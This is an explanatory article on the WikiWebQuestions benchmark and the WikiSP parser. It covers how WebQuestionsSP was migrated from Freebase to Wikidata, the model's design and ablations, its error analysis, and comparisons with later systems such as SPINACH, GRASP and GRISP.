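# WikiSP and WikiWebQuestions: answering questions from Wikidata with a fine-tuned language model

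## How the WikiWebQuestions dataset was made from WebQuestionsSP

WikiWebQuestions is a set of 4,316 questions from Google's search suggestions. Each comes with a formal query that retrieves the answer from Wikidata, a public database of facts that the Wikimedia Foundation runs and volunteers continuously edit. WikiSP is a language model that writes such queries. Researchers at Stanford University's Open Virtual Assistant Lab built both. Xu, Liu and colleagues presented them in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* at the 2023 meeting of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

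The paper addresses hallucination, in which a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 states a falsehood as confidently as it states everything else. A Wikidata entry can also be wrong, but a reader can look it up. Because few people know how to query Wikidata, the paper proposes using a model to translate the question into a query, answering from Wikidata where that works, and falling back on GPT-3 only where it fails.

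### Wikidata, SPARQL and the scores

Wikidata stores each fact as a triple: a subject, a property and an object. Names are ambiguous and differ between languages, so every entity has an identifier that begins with Q (a QID) and every property has one that begins with P (a PID). Stanford University is Q41506, and the property "founded by" is P112. A triple with those two identifiers and a person's QID in third place records one founder. To put the question "Who founded Stanford?" in SPARQL, the query language for Wikidata, one writes the triple with a variable where the unknown belongs:

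```
SELECT ?x WHERE { wd:Q41506 wdt:P112 ?x. }
```

The prefix wd: marks an entity, and wdt: marks a property. The query returns the third element of every matching triple. Harder questions need several triples that share a variable.

A semantic parser translates an English question into a SPARQL query. It has to choose the right property out of thousands, and it needs the QID of each entity the question names. An entity linker supplies the QIDs. For example, it finds "Stanford" in a question and matches it to the university rather than to Leland Stanford, the railroad magnate, who has a separate QID.

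Researchers score a parser by running its query and comparing the results with the gold answers, which are the results of the dataset's own query (the gold query). Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the two sets of answers are identical. F1 gives partial credit. For each question, it is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number returned plus the number of gold answers. Suppose a company has four founders, and the parser's query returns three people, two of them correct. F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57, or 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, while EM is zero. If the parser gets a second question entirely right, its EM over the two questions is 50 and its average F1 is 79.

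Neither score depends on the query itself, so a parser can get full marks with a query that differs from the gold one. Xu, Culhane and colleagues give an example in *Complementing GPT-3 with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing over Wikidata*, the May 2023 preprint of the conference paper. For the question "What is South America made up of?", the gold query lists the parts of the continent. Their parser searched for countries whose continent is South America and got the same answers.

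### From search suggestions to Freebase queries

The questions in WikiWebQuestions come from WebQuestions, a dataset made in 2013, ten years before the WikiSP parser. Its makers crawled Google's suggestion service, which completes a half-typed search with popular ones, and kept the questions it suggested. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked up the answers on the website of Freebase, a database of facts that Metaweb launched in 2007 and Google bought in 2010. WebQuestions has 5,810 questions. They are short, tend to be about famous people and places, and often give only part of a name.

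In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) checked a sample of 50 questions and found that the workers had given a fully correct answer set for only 66%. The workers did worst on questions with several right answers, fully answering 43% of the 14 in the sample. This is because someone who types out a list by hand will miss items that a query would return.

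Yih and colleagues at Microsoft Research re-annotated the whole dataset with SPARQL queries over Freebase. Five annotators who knew Freebase used an interface that split the job into steps. For "who voiced meg on family guy?" an annotator would pick the character Meg Griffin as the starting point, choose the relation that leads from a character to an actor, and then add filters for the series and for voice performances. The software assembled the query from these choices. In a test on 50 questions, an expert using the interface took 21 seconds per question and got 94% right. Finding answers to the same questions by hand on the Freebase website took the expert 82 seconds per question, with 92% right.

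The resulting dataset, WebQuestionsSP, has queries for 4,737 questions. The annotators could not write a complete query for the other 1,073. Some had no clear meaning ("where did romans go?"), and others were unsuited to a database of facts ("where to watch tv online for free in canada?"). In other cases, Freebase lacked the necessary data. According to the documentation in Microsoft's *WEBQUESTIONSSP v1.0*, it recorded only each country's present currency, so nobody could write a working query for Russia's currency ten years earlier.

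According to the same documentation, about 97% of the questions fit a simple form that starts at an entity in the question, follows one or two relations, and applies some constraints. The annotators wrote the remaining 3% by hand.

### Why the dataset had to move

WebQuestionsSP appeared in August 2016, after its database, Freebase, had closed. In its *Announcement* (2014), Google had said that Freebase would stop accepting edits on 31 March 2015, and had pointed developers to Wikidata. Freebase's programming interfaces ran for almost a year longer than originally scheduled. On 2 May 2016, Douglas (2016) announced in *So long and thanks for all the data!* that Google would switch them off that day and leave the data available for download.

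The WebQuestionsSP queries run on a frozen copy of Freebase from 9 August 2015, and Microsoft defined "now" in every question as 10 August 2015. The dataset's gold answer to a question about Peru's current president is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a system that names the actual current president is marked wrong.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked 100 WebQuestionsSP questions by hand and judged only 52 of the answers correct, far below the 94% that Yih and colleagues measured. The samples are small (the margin on 52 out of 100 is about ten points either way), and Zhang and colleagues also counted ambiguous and badly posed questions as faults. Still, part of the drop is due to answers that have gone out of date. Moving to a database that is still being updated can fix those answers, but not an ambiguous question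 such as "What does George Wilson do for a living?", where several well-known people and characters share the name.

### The migration

Converting a query from Freebase to Wikidata requires replacing each Freebase entity and relation with its Wikidata counterpart. Google had already published a mapping of entities, which its *Data Dumps* page still offers, and Wikidata's volunteers had made one for relations. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues describe a tool that used both mappings to convert about 60% of the dataset automatically. One author converted the rest by hand, so the gold queries for between 1,700 and 1,900 questions depend on one person's judgment. That author took no part in tuning the model, which was a sensible precaution because an annotator who knows what the parser tends to write might start to write similar queries.

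Writing the gold queries required many judgments because Wikidata has no fixed schema. Freebase prescribed which properties belong to which kind of thing, but in Wikidata any entity can take any property, and editors record the same sort of fact in different ways. For example, a query for the books a person wrote can look for books whose "author" is that person, or it can start from the person and follow "notable works" to the ones that are books. The second query runs faster, but many writers have no "notable works" entry, and those who do often have a partial list. The rule was to choose the path that gives the most complete answers and is most widely available among entities of the same kind, so the gold query uses "author".

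This is a good rule for a benchmark because the gold query would still work with another writer's name. However, a parser that chooses "notable works" has interpreted the question correctly but still fails the exact match whenever that shorter list leaves out a book.

Xu and colleagues also cleaned up the wording of WebQuestionsSP questions such as "who does Ronaldinho play for now in 2011?", in which the year contradicts "now". They deleted the year so that the question refers to live data. However, Ronaldinho has since retired, so the edited question has no current club as its answer.

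### The questions that dropped out

Wikidata is far bigger than Freebase was, but it lacks some of what Freebase contained, such as countries' trade partners. All questions about those had to be removed. The table gives the count at each stage.

| Dataset | Training | Dev | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP (2016) | 3,098 | none | 1,639 | 4,737 |
| Preprint, all questions (WWQ-SP) | 2,431 | 500 | 1,560 | 4,491 |
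| Preprint, questions with an answer (WWQ) | 2,431 | 438 | 1,384 | 4,253 |
| Conference version (2023) | 2,431 | 454 | 1,431 | 4,316 |

WikiWebQuestions has 4,316 questions, 421 (9%) fewer than the 4,737 in WebQuestionsSP. Researchers use the dev set to make design choices and the test set to compute the final score.

The preprint used a different parser and handled the lost questions differently. In it, Xu and colleagues dropped only about 5% of WebQuestionsSP outright. They reported that about 12% of the remaining questions had sensible queries but no answer in Wikidata. For example, Wikidata recorded the religions of many countries but had nothing for Australia. They argued that a parser should understand such questions anyway, and kept them in a separate version, WWQ-SP, on which they scored the query and ignored the answer. They left these questions out of the dev and test sets of the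 version called WWQ.

The 9% is an average, and the test set probably lost a larger share than the rest. In the preprint, the dev set is the last 500 questions of the old training set. The conference version has a training set of exactly the same size, so it very likely kept that arrangement. If so, training and dev together lost 213 of their 3,098 questions (7%), while the test set, which produces the headline score, lost 208 of 1,639 (13%).

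Removing these questions inflates estimates of coverage, meaning the share of people's questions that Wikidata can answer. If a parser answered 70% of the 1,431 test questions correctly, it would get 1,002 right. That is 61% of the 1,639 questions in the WebQuestionsSP test set, assuming the parser would fail on every question removed. The 4,316 questions that remain across the whole dataset are only 74% of the original WebQuestions. Wikidata's limits don't explain all of that last gap, because no source could answer "where did romans go?" Still, a percentage on WikiWebQuestions covers only questions that two rounds of annotators had already found to suit a database, so it is not a share of what people type into a search box.

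Removing the questions without answers also removes a useful test. When asked about Australia's religion, a good parser writes the right query, gets no result and gives no answer. A worse parser picks a related property and returns a false answer attributed to Wikidata. A test set in which every question has an answer rarely exposes this error. That is a real gap for a system promoted as trustworthy, and the WWQ-SP version only partly closed it, since it marked queries as right or wrong without considering the results they returned.

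### What a stored query can and cannot keep fresh

Yih and colleagues argued in 2016 for storing queries instead of answers, because the query for "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" stays the same even if the answer changes. WikiWebQuestions stores gold queries, which anyone can rerun to get a current answer key. For the preprint, Xu and colleagues retrieved all answers as of May 2023. Comparisons with language models need current answers because the models learn from recent text, and an up-to-date response would look wrong beside a 2015 answer that has since changed.

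A stored query still works when the facts change, but it may fail when editors change how they record them. If they move a kind of fact from one property to another, the gold query returns an incomplete list or nothing. Many queries also depend on Wikidata's hierarchy of classes. The gold query for the films that Selena Gomez acted in matches entities that list her as a cast member and are instances of "film" or any of its direct or indirect subclasses. An editor who rearranges those subclasses can change the answer without editing any fact about Gomez.

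Wikidata held 12 billion facts in May 2023, according to the preprint, and around 20 billion triples by 2026, according to *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026). Because its contents change so much, two research groups that run the same gold queries a year or two apart are scoring their systems against different answers, and a gap of a point or two between the systems may come from the database. Saving the answers from a given date would fix the comparison, but the saved answers would become outdated. Systems being compared should all answer from the same copy of Wikidata.

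### How simple the queries are

Later researchers agree that most of the dataset's questions are easy to express in SPARQL. Walter and Bast found an average of 1.24 triples per query, so a typical question, such as "Who founded Stanford?", involves one known entity, one property and one unknown. Only 13.9% of the queries use features they class as advanced, and nearly all of those are property paths, which the Selena Gomez query uses to match subclasses of "film".

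In *QAWiki*, a 2025 paper that introduced another Wikidata dataset, Moya Loustaunau and Hogan counted 1,885 WikiWebQuestions queries, the same number as in the conference version's dev and test sets combined. Of these, 48 sort their results, as questions about the biggest or latest of something require. None groups results to count them, and none is a yes-or-no query.

*SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) took 320 queries from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with SPARQL. It reports 8.89 clauses per query for this dataset and 2.63 for WikiWebQuestions. These figures can't be compared with the 1.24 triples above, because Liu and colleagues count each triple, filter and sorting instruction as a clause, as well as the SELECT line that begins every query. The query for "Who founded Stanford?" has one triple and two clauses. Walter and Bast report 4.62 triples per query for the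 SPINACH dataset, so by either measure its queries are on average between three and four times as long as those in WikiWebQuestions.

Longer queries are not necessarily a better test. Moya Loustaunau and Hogan find many SPINACH questions unnatural, more like a query read aloud than something a person would ask. The short queries in WikiWebQuestions fairly reflect popular searches, with the awkward ones removed.

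The dataset's repetition is a more serious weakness. Ignoring the specific entities, properties and values, Walter and Bast count 187 distinct query patterns in the 4,316 queries, an average of 23 questions per pattern. Liu and colleagues, who use different counting rules, find 176. They also find that the whole dataset uses only 189 properties, about 6% of the roughly 3,000 that the preprint estimates are useful for answering questions. Most of the patterns and properties in the test set also appear in the 2,431 training questions, so a high score doesn't show that a parser can handle others. Xu and colleagues attribute the good accuracy of a parser trained on these questions alone to the many similar questions in the training and test sets.

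## How WikiSP turns a question into a Wikidata query

Even the short queries in WikiWebQuestions are hard to write because they contain many arbitrary numbers. Xu and colleagues use the question "What car models does GM make?" to explain how WikiSP handles these numbers.

### From question to answer

The question first goes to ReFinED, an entity linker published in 2022. ReFinED finds words that are likely to be a name, then compares them with numerical summaries of Wikidata's entities to identify which one the name refers to. For this question it returns General Motors, Q81965. It misses "automobile model", a domain entity that the query also needs. A domain entity is a Wikidata entity that names a class of things, such as "country" or "film". Classes have QIDs, just as companies do, but entity linkers mostly look for particular people, places and organizations.

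The language model then receives the question together with the linker's results, and writes a query. It uses a modified SPARQL in which properties and domain entities appear by name:

| Standard SPARQL | Modified SPARQL |
|---|---|
| `SELECT DISTINCT ?x WHERE {` | `SELECT DISTINCT ?x WHERE {` |
| `?x wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q3231690.` | `?x wdt:instance_of/wdt:subclass_of* wd:automobile_model.` |
| `?x wdt:P176 wd:Q81965. }` | `?x wdt:manufacturer wd:Q81965. }` |

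The second row matches anything that is an instance of "automobile model" or of one of its subclasses. The third row keeps only what General Motors manufactures. General Motors stays as an ID number because the linker has already supplied that number, so the model only has to copy it.

Ordinary software then turns the names back into identifiers. *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) reports that, for properties, WikiSP looks for one whose label exactly matches the name and, if there is none, uses Wikidata's search function. Wikidata runs the finished query and returns the car models. If the query returns nothing, the system asks GPT-3 instead.

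### Why properties and classes appear by name

Wikidata has more than 10,000 properties and over 150,000 domain entities. The ID for the property "manufacturer" is P176, which a model can write correctly only by memorizing it, since nothing about the ID suggests manufacturing. The word "manufacturer" is easy to get from "make" in a question, and a language model may produce it even if no training question used that property.

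To test the idea, Xu and colleagues trained a version that writes numbers instead of names for properties and domain entities. Its exact match (EM) on the dev set was 73.6, against 75.6 for the full system, a difference of nine questions out of 454. This result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because two separately trained models usually disagree on more than nine questions, with some going each way. If, for example, only the version with names was right on 17 questions and only the version with numbers was right on 8, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

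One likely reason for the small gain is that the whole dataset uses only 189 properties, so the model has few numbers to memorize. A later experiment by Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), described in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, supports this explanation. Their method, PGMR, goes further than WikiSP because the model never writes an identifier. It writes a label and a short description for every entity and property, and a separate program looks for the label in a stored list. If there is no match, or more than one, the program picks the entry whose label and description are closest in meaning to what the model wrote.

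They compared PGMR with two alternatives. In direct generation, the model writes the identifiers without looking them up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first searches for likely identifiers and adds them to the prompt. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as WikiSP. The questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, a Wikidata dataset with about 6,000 test questions.

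| Method | All entities right | All properties right | Answer F1 | Queries with a hallucinated identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 1.5% | 61.2% | 19.9 | 89.8% |
| RAG | 90.2% | 91.8% | 81.7 | 7.2% |
| PGMR | 94.3% | 93.2% | 88.7 | 0.0% |

With direct generation, the model got all the properties right in 61% of queries but all the entities right in fewer than 2%. T5-Small, a much smaller model, got all the properties right in 90% and all the entities right in 43%. So a model can memorize the numeric IDs of properties that recur in its training data. Memorization works less well for entities, because there are 100 million of them and most questions name one that the training data never mentioned. The linker still supplied the entities in the numeric version of WikiSP, so the ablation did not test the effect of numeric IDs on entities, where they reduce accuracy most.

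The last column shows zero because Sharma and colleagues call an identifier hallucinated only if it is missing from the stored list, and PGMR takes its identifiers from that list. A real identifier for the wrong entity doesn't count as hallucinated. The list held only the identifiers that occur in the dataset. When they made the entity list nine times longer by adding irrelevant entries, the share of correct queries fell by about 4%, but even the longer list was far smaller than Wikidata.

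PGMR can also refuse to answer when even the closest entry is a poor match. A stricter match threshold rejects more questions about entities missing from the list, but also some that PGMR could have answered.

On QALD-10, a set of 394 harder questions, PGMR with Llama still had a higher F1 than RAG (39.4 against 35.5). However, RAG got all the entities right in more queries (60% against 54%), as it did with both of the other models tested. This gives some support to WikiSP's mixed approach, which finds most entities before the model writes the query and looks up the properties afterwards.

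### Whether the names are unique

Replacing a number with a name is safe only if the name refers to only one number. Xu and colleagues describe the names of both properties and domain entities as unique, which is essentially correct for properties. According to Wikimedia's *Constraints*, which documents the software behind Wikidata, no two properties may have the same label in the same language. However, two properties created at the same moment can end up with the same label, according to *Prevent creation of properties having the same label*, a report on Wikimedia's issue tracker. The developers declined to fix this, and it must rarely matter.

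The claim is wrong for domain entities. They are ordinary Wikidata items, and two items may share a label as long as their descriptions differ. Wikidata's glossary gives the example of "Cambridge", which is the label of many places. Two classes can share a name in the same way, and the software then has to choose between them, although the paper assumes there is no choice. This probably does little harm on popular questions, where the intended class is usually the best-known one with that name.

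Property names also change. Pellissier Tanon and Kaffee (2018) studied these changes using the editing history of Wikidata's property labels. When an editor renames a property, its PID stays the same, but a model trained on the old name will keep writing that name. The exact match then fails, and the system has to rely on search. Search may still find the property if the old name is kept as an alias, although Wikimedia's issue tracker, Phabricator, lists unique property aliases only as an open request. PIDs are harder for a model to learn but avoid this problem.

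### What happens when the linker misses an entity

If the linker misses an entity that isn't a class, WikiSP can write a mention (the words the question uses for the entity) in place of its QID. Software then looks up the mention in Wikidata and takes the most popular match.

The model learns to do this from training questions on which the linker failed. One is "What year did giants win the world series?" ReFinED found the San Francisco Giants (Q308966) but missed the World Series (Q265538). In the query that the model learns to write, the Giants appear as a QID and the World Series as a mention:

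```
?y wdt:sports_season_of_league_or_competition wd:world_series.
```

This line matches the seasons of the World Series. The rest of the query keeps the ones the Giants won and returns their dates. When the model writes `world_series` in answer to a new question, the software replaces it with Q265538.

Taking the most popular match is reasonable for "world series", which has one famous meaning, but it would be riskier for "giants", which is also the name of a New York football team. Unlike a lookup by popularity, a linker can use the rest of the question to tell the two meanings apart.

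The ablations support this. Removing the linker lowers dev EM from 75.6 to 66.5, a loss of 41 questions and by far the largest effect that Xu and colleagues measured. Removing mentions lowers it to 73.3, a loss of ten questions. That is only one more than the nine gained by using names, but mentions also helped in the preprint, which used a different model. There they raised dev EM to 69.4 from 64.8 or 67.1, depending on how the version without them was trained.

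WikiSP's lookup could be better, because the model doesn't get to choose among search results for a mention. In one experiment, Walter and Bast had a model write names for everything and took the top search result for each. This gave an EM of 65.4 on the same dev set, close to WikiSP without its linker. When they also trained the model to choose among the top ten results, EM rose to 77.5. Their model, Qwen2.5 7B, is newer than WikiSP's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the ablations above, but the 12-point gain comes from the choice alone.

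### Training

WikiSP is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. The training data combines the 2,431 WikiWebQuestions training questions with Alpaca, a general set of about 52,000 instructions and responses. Xu and colleagues repeated the WikiWebQuestions part five times, which raised the share of training examples that are Wikidata queries from less than one in twenty to about one in five. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 2e-5, and each run took about three hours.

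Each training question comes with the entities that ReFinED found, including its mistakes. In 215 cases ReFinED returned extra entities, which the model has to learn to ignore. In 137 cases it missed entities, so the target query uses mentions in their place.

There is little evidence that training on the kind of input the model will get in use helps, though the approach is reasonable. Among the versions without mentions, the one trained on ReFinED's output scored 73.3 and the one trained on perfect entities scored 72.2, a difference of five questions. A similar comparison in the preprint gave the opposite result. Filling in the entities that ReFinED had missed raised EM from 64.8 to 67.1.

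The researchers fine-tuned ReFinED on the WikiWebQuestions training set, so it probably makes fewer mistakes on those questions than on new ones. The parser therefore encounters too few linking errors during training, and neither version addresses this.

### Where the parser fails

The full system got 343 of the 454 dev questions exactly right. Xu and colleagues sorted the other 111 by the cause of the error.

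Entity linking accounts for 35.1% of the failures, or 39 questions. The parser can use a mention when the linker misses an entity, but it cannot recover when the linker supplies the wrong one. This often happens with fictional characters, because Wikidata may have separate entities for the character in the book and in the film. Sometimes the parser writes a suitable mention but the lookup fails. For "Where did the allied invasion of France take place?" it wrote "allied invasion of France", but the search found no entity under that name.

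In 17.1% of the failures, the parser chose the wrong property. The paper's overview of the system includes an example. For the question "Where did Bronx take place?", the linker correctly finds the film *A Bronx Tale*, but the parser uses "filming location" instead of "narrative location". The system therefore answers New Jersey and New York, where the crew shot the film.

Another 5.4% lack a domain constraint, the line of the query that specifies what kind of thing to return. Without the "automobile model" line in the GM example, the query would return everything Wikidata lists General Motors as making, not just car models.

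The researchers judged the parser's queries for 20 questions, 18.0% of the failures, to be acceptable alternatives to the gold queries. For "What did Boudicca do?", the gold query uses "position held" and the parser used "occupation", and either is a fair reading. If all 20 counted as correct, dev EM would be 80.0. This is probably an upper limit, because the researchers were judging their own system.

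### The design in the preprint

The preprint used a more elaborate method to choose a property. The right property often depends on the entity. "Where is X?" is about "headquarters location" if X is a company and "residence" if X is a person. Xu and colleagues grouped such properties by hand into "super-properties". The parser only had to write "location", and software tried each property in that group in a fixed order until it found one with a value. For other super-properties, the software combined the values of every property in the group. "Partner", for example, returned both spouses and unmarried partners.

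That parser was a fine-tuned BART-large, with about 400 million parameters. It wrote queries in ThingTalk, a language for virtual assistants, and a converter turned them into SPARQL. Since 2,431 questions cover very little of Wikidata, the researchers used grammar templates to generate 272,474 synthetic examples, organized around 180 broad classes from Schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling data on web pages. They also swapped different names and values into the real questions, which brought the total to 403,034 training examples.

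The synthetic examples made up about two thirds of the training data but added only 4.2 points to EM on the preprint's test set. EM was 54.8 when the model was trained with only the augmented real questions, 28.3 with only the synthetic ones and 59.0 with both.

The conference version dropped the synthetic data, ThingTalk and the super-properties, and used a model about 17 times larger. Exact match on the dev set rose from 69.4 to 75.6, though the two versions used slightly different sets of questions. The result shows that a language model with broad pretraining could do without the synthetic data on this benchmark, but because everything changed at once, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the larger model. The conference paper didn't test whether super-properties would have fixed some of the 19 wrong-property errors.

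### The released model

The trained model became public after the paper was published. In December 2023 Tilman Bayer wrote in *"LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less" with Wikidata* that the data and evaluation code were available and the researchers were still working on releasing the models. The lab opened a repository for *llama-7b-wikiwebquestions* (2024) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 9 March 2024. It has also posted the 13.5-gigabyte weights of *llama-7b-wikiwebquestions-qald7*, a version also trained on QALD-7, a small set of Wikidata questions. On that version's model card, the lab specifies a non-commercial license and asks users to first get Meta's permission to use the original LLaMA.

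Researchers can retrain the parser with a newer base model. The University of Freiburg's *GRISP material* includes the output of two retrained versions, one using Qwen2.5 7B and one using LLaMA2 7B.

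## How accurate WikiSP is, and how later systems compare

WikiSP returned exactly the gold answers to about 937 of the 1,431 test questions in WikiWebQuestions, an exact match (EM) score of 65.5. Its F1 score was 71.9. On the 454 dev questions, it scored 75.6 EM and 76.9 F1.

The ten-point difference in EM is too large to be luck, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points with sets of these sizes. The preprint's parser had a similar gap (69.4 on dev, 59.0 on test), which Xu and colleagues attributed to using the dev set for validation during training. Validation usually means scoring the model at intervals and keeping the version that scores best, so that version's dev score is partly luck. But on 454 questions this selection typically adds two or three points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

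The test questions may also be slightly harder. SPINACH, an agent described below that was not trained on WikiWebQuestions, scored 61.2 EM on dev and 59.9 on test. That drop of 1.3 points leaves most of WikiSP's gap unexplained. The dev questions were taken from the old training set, so they may also resemble the remaining training questions more closely than the test questions do, which would help WikiSP but not SPINACH. Whatever the cause, the ablation scores in the previous section all come from the dev set, so they overestimate accuracy on new questions.

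The gap in F1 between the dev and test sets is only five points. Partial credit adds 1.3 points to WikiSP's score on dev and 6.4 on test, and it's unclear why the gain is larger on test.

The preprint's 59.0 EM was measured on a test set with 47 fewer questions than the conference version's. If the other questions stayed the same, the new parser's lead on the larger set is between 5.1 points (if the old parser would have answered all 47 correctly) and 8.4 points (if it would have answered none correctly). The improvement is therefore real, unless changes to the gold queries or to Wikidata account for some of it.

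Xu and colleagues report that the best F1 score on WebQuestionsSP, the original Freebase version of the benchmark, was then 78.8. It came from DecAF, which generates both queries and direct answers and combines them. That score is only loosely comparable with WikiSP's 71.9 because the Freebase test set has 208 more questions and Freebase had a fixed schema. A later parser, GRISP, allows a better comparison of the two benchmarks because Walter and Bast trained and tested it on each. It scored 76.0 F1 on the Freebase version and 79.5 on the Wikidata version. Wikidata's looser structure therefore doesn't seem to make the benchmark harder overall, perhaps because the migration removed some difficult questions.

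### QALD-7

Xu and colleagues also tested WikiSP on QALD-7, a 2017 competition dataset with 100 training questions and 50 test questions. WikiSP scored 38.0 EM (19 of the 50 test questions) and 43.6 F1.

WikiSP's developers claimed a lead of 3.6 points in F1 over WDAqua, an earlier question-answering system. That lead depends on the F1 of 40.0 that WDAqua's developers published. The competition's organizers reported 55.2 for the same system, which would put WikiSP 11.6 points behind. Even with the lower figure, a lead of 3.6 points on 50 questions equals the credit for fewer than two questions, so the result doesn't establish that WikiSP was better.

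WikiSP seems to depend on having many training questions similar to the ones it will face. A newer base model didn't help. Walter and Bast rebuilt WikiSP with Qwen2.5 7B, and it scored 38.9 F1 on QALD-7.

### SPINACH: harder questions and an agent

In 2024, the same Stanford lab released SPINACH, a dataset of 320 queries from a Wikidata help forum, along with an agent of the same name. Liu and colleagues found 2,171 forum discussions that ended in a working query with results of a manageable size, and took a random sample of 920. Three of the researchers went through the sample by hand, discarding queries about the upkeep of Wikimedia's own sites, removing code that only formatted the results or made the query faster, and writing a question to match each query they kept. One question asks which instruments people from the University of Washington School of Music play, and how many people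 play each.

The SPINACH system is an agent, a language model that works in steps and receives the result of each step before choosing the next. It can search Wikidata by name, open an entity's entry, look at examples of how editors use a property, run a query, or stop. Its instructions are to begin with small pieces of the query and check each one. It can take up to 15 steps, plus some extra ones for undoing mistakes.

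On the question about instruments, the agent first found the School of Music and the properties it needed. It then wrote a full query using Q1063349 as the university's ID, without looking it up. The query returned nothing, and simpler queries also failed. The agent then opened the entry for Q1063349 and found that it was a hamlet in Russia. It searched for the correct ID and finished the query on its 13th step. WikiSP writes only one query and cannot detect such an error.

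Liu and colleagues ran both systems on the 165 test questions of the SPINACH dataset. They gave WikiSP the correct entities to make the task easier for it.

| Test set | WikiSP (LLaMA 7B) EM | WikiSP F1 | SPINACH agent (GPT-4o) EM | SPINACH agent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINACH | 1.2 | 7.1 | 16.4 | 45.3 |
| QALD-7 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 65.5 | 71.9 | 59.9 | 70.3 |

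WikiSP got two of the 165 questions exactly right. Part of the reason is that it had learned to write one-column queries, the only kind in WikiWebQuestions, while the SPINACH queries return 2.5 columns on average. It therefore had little chance of an exact match on many of these questions. If a question asks for ten people and their dates of birth, and a parser returns only the people, it gets an EM of zero and an F1 of 67 under Liu and colleagues' scoring rules. But WikiSP's F1 was 7.1, so it usually failed to find even the first column.

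Some of this failure is due to the training data. After Walter and Bast retrained their rebuilt WikiSP on a much larger and more varied set of queries, its F1 on SPINACH was 14.7, about twice the original score but far below the agent's.

On WikiWebQuestions, the agent came within 1.6 points of WikiSP's F1 without any training on the dataset. It was 5.6 points behind on EM, which means it returned answers that only partly matched the gold answers more often than WikiSP did. One would expect this from a system that interprets the questions correctly but hasn't learned the annotators' conventions for answering them.

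### GRASP and GRISP

Researchers at the University of Freiburg have since built a stronger system of each kind. Their agent, GRASP (Walter and Bast, 2025), has tools similar to SPINACH's but adds more specific searches, such as one that covers only the properties a particular entity has. It also works on Freebase and other databases. To save money, the researchers tested it on random samples of 200 questions per benchmark. With GPT-4.1 and no examples, GRASP scored 75.3 F1 on the WikiWebQuestions sample. The SPINACH agent's saved answers scored 68.3 F1 on the same sample.

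GRASP's result comes from a sample of 200 questions, which has a margin of error of up to six points either way, so it isn't clearly better than WikiSP's 71.9 on the full test set.

GRISP is a fine-tuned parser like WikiSP, based on Qwen2.5 7B. It first writes a query in which every entity and property appears by name, then replaces the names with Wikidata identifiers one at a time, from left to right. For the question "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?" it searches for "Pulp Fiction" and selects the 1994 film from the results. It then retrieves that film's properties from Wikidata and searches only those for "director". If it can't complete the query with one candidate, it goes back and tries another. WikiSP looks up a property's name without checking whether the entity has that property.

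GRISP scored 79.5 F1 on the full test set, while WikiSP rebuilt on the same base model scored 70.2. The nine-point improvement therefore comes from GRISP's method rather than from a newer model. On the dev set, a GRISP model with half a billion parameters matched the rebuilt WikiSP, which has seven billion.

The table gives the main test results on WikiWebQuestions.

| System | Language model | Uses the training questions | Test questions | F1 |
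|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSP (2023) | LLaMA 7B | yes | 1,431 | 71.9 |
| WikiSP, rebuilt (2026) | Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 1,431 | 70.2 |
| GRISP (2026) | Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 1,431 | 79.5 |
| SPINACH agent (2024) | GPT-4o | no | full test set | 70.3 |
| GRASP (2025) | GPT-4.1 | no | 200 | 75.3 |
| GRASP (2025) | GPT-4.1 mini | no | 200 | 71.5 |
| GRASP, three similar examples (2025) | GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 200 | 79.7 |

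### What a high score on WikiWebQuestions rewards

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether GRASP was given three training questions, with their gold queries, before answering. These examples were the ones most similar to the question being answered, and they raised F1 by 8.2 points. Three random examples didn't help (F1 was 70.5). Qwen2.5 72B showed the same pattern, scoring 68.7 with no examples, 66.4 with random ones and 76.2 with similar ones. Random examples show a model what the dataset's queries look like in general, and they didn't help, so the benefit must come from seeing how the annotators handled nearly the same question.

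Walter and Bast studied this further in their 2026 paper on the Wikidata Query Logs dataset. They took real queries sent to Wikidata's public query service in 2017 and 2018, and had a language model repair each one and write questions to match. The dataset pairs 335,450 queries with questions. For the experiment, they used 82,661 training queries from an earlier release and trained GRISP in three ways.

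| Test set | Trained on query logs only | Trained on earlier datasets | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions | 54.5 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| QALD-7 | 70.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| QALD-10 | 49.9 | 32.4 | 40.3 |
| SPINACH | 29.4 | 4.1 | 32.5 |

All figures are F1 scores. The earlier datasets include the training questions of WikiWebQuestions, QALD-7 and QALD-10. Training on the logs alone gave better results than training on these datasets for both QALD sets and SPINACH, even though it used no QALD training questions. On WikiWebQuestions, the model trained on the logs scored 24 points lower.

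Walter and Bast argue that the logs model writes sensible queries for WikiWebQuestions but loses credit because it hasn't learned the dataset's conventions, which a model can learn only from the dataset's own training questions. One such convention is the choice between "position held" and "occupation" for a question about what someone did. As evidence, they had GPT-4.1 mini compare the outputs of the first two models, giving it the question, both queries and their results, but not the gold query. It rated the logs model, which has a much lower F1, as better on 51.1% of the WikiWebQuestions test questions and the other model as better on 33.1%, with ties on the remaining 15.8%.

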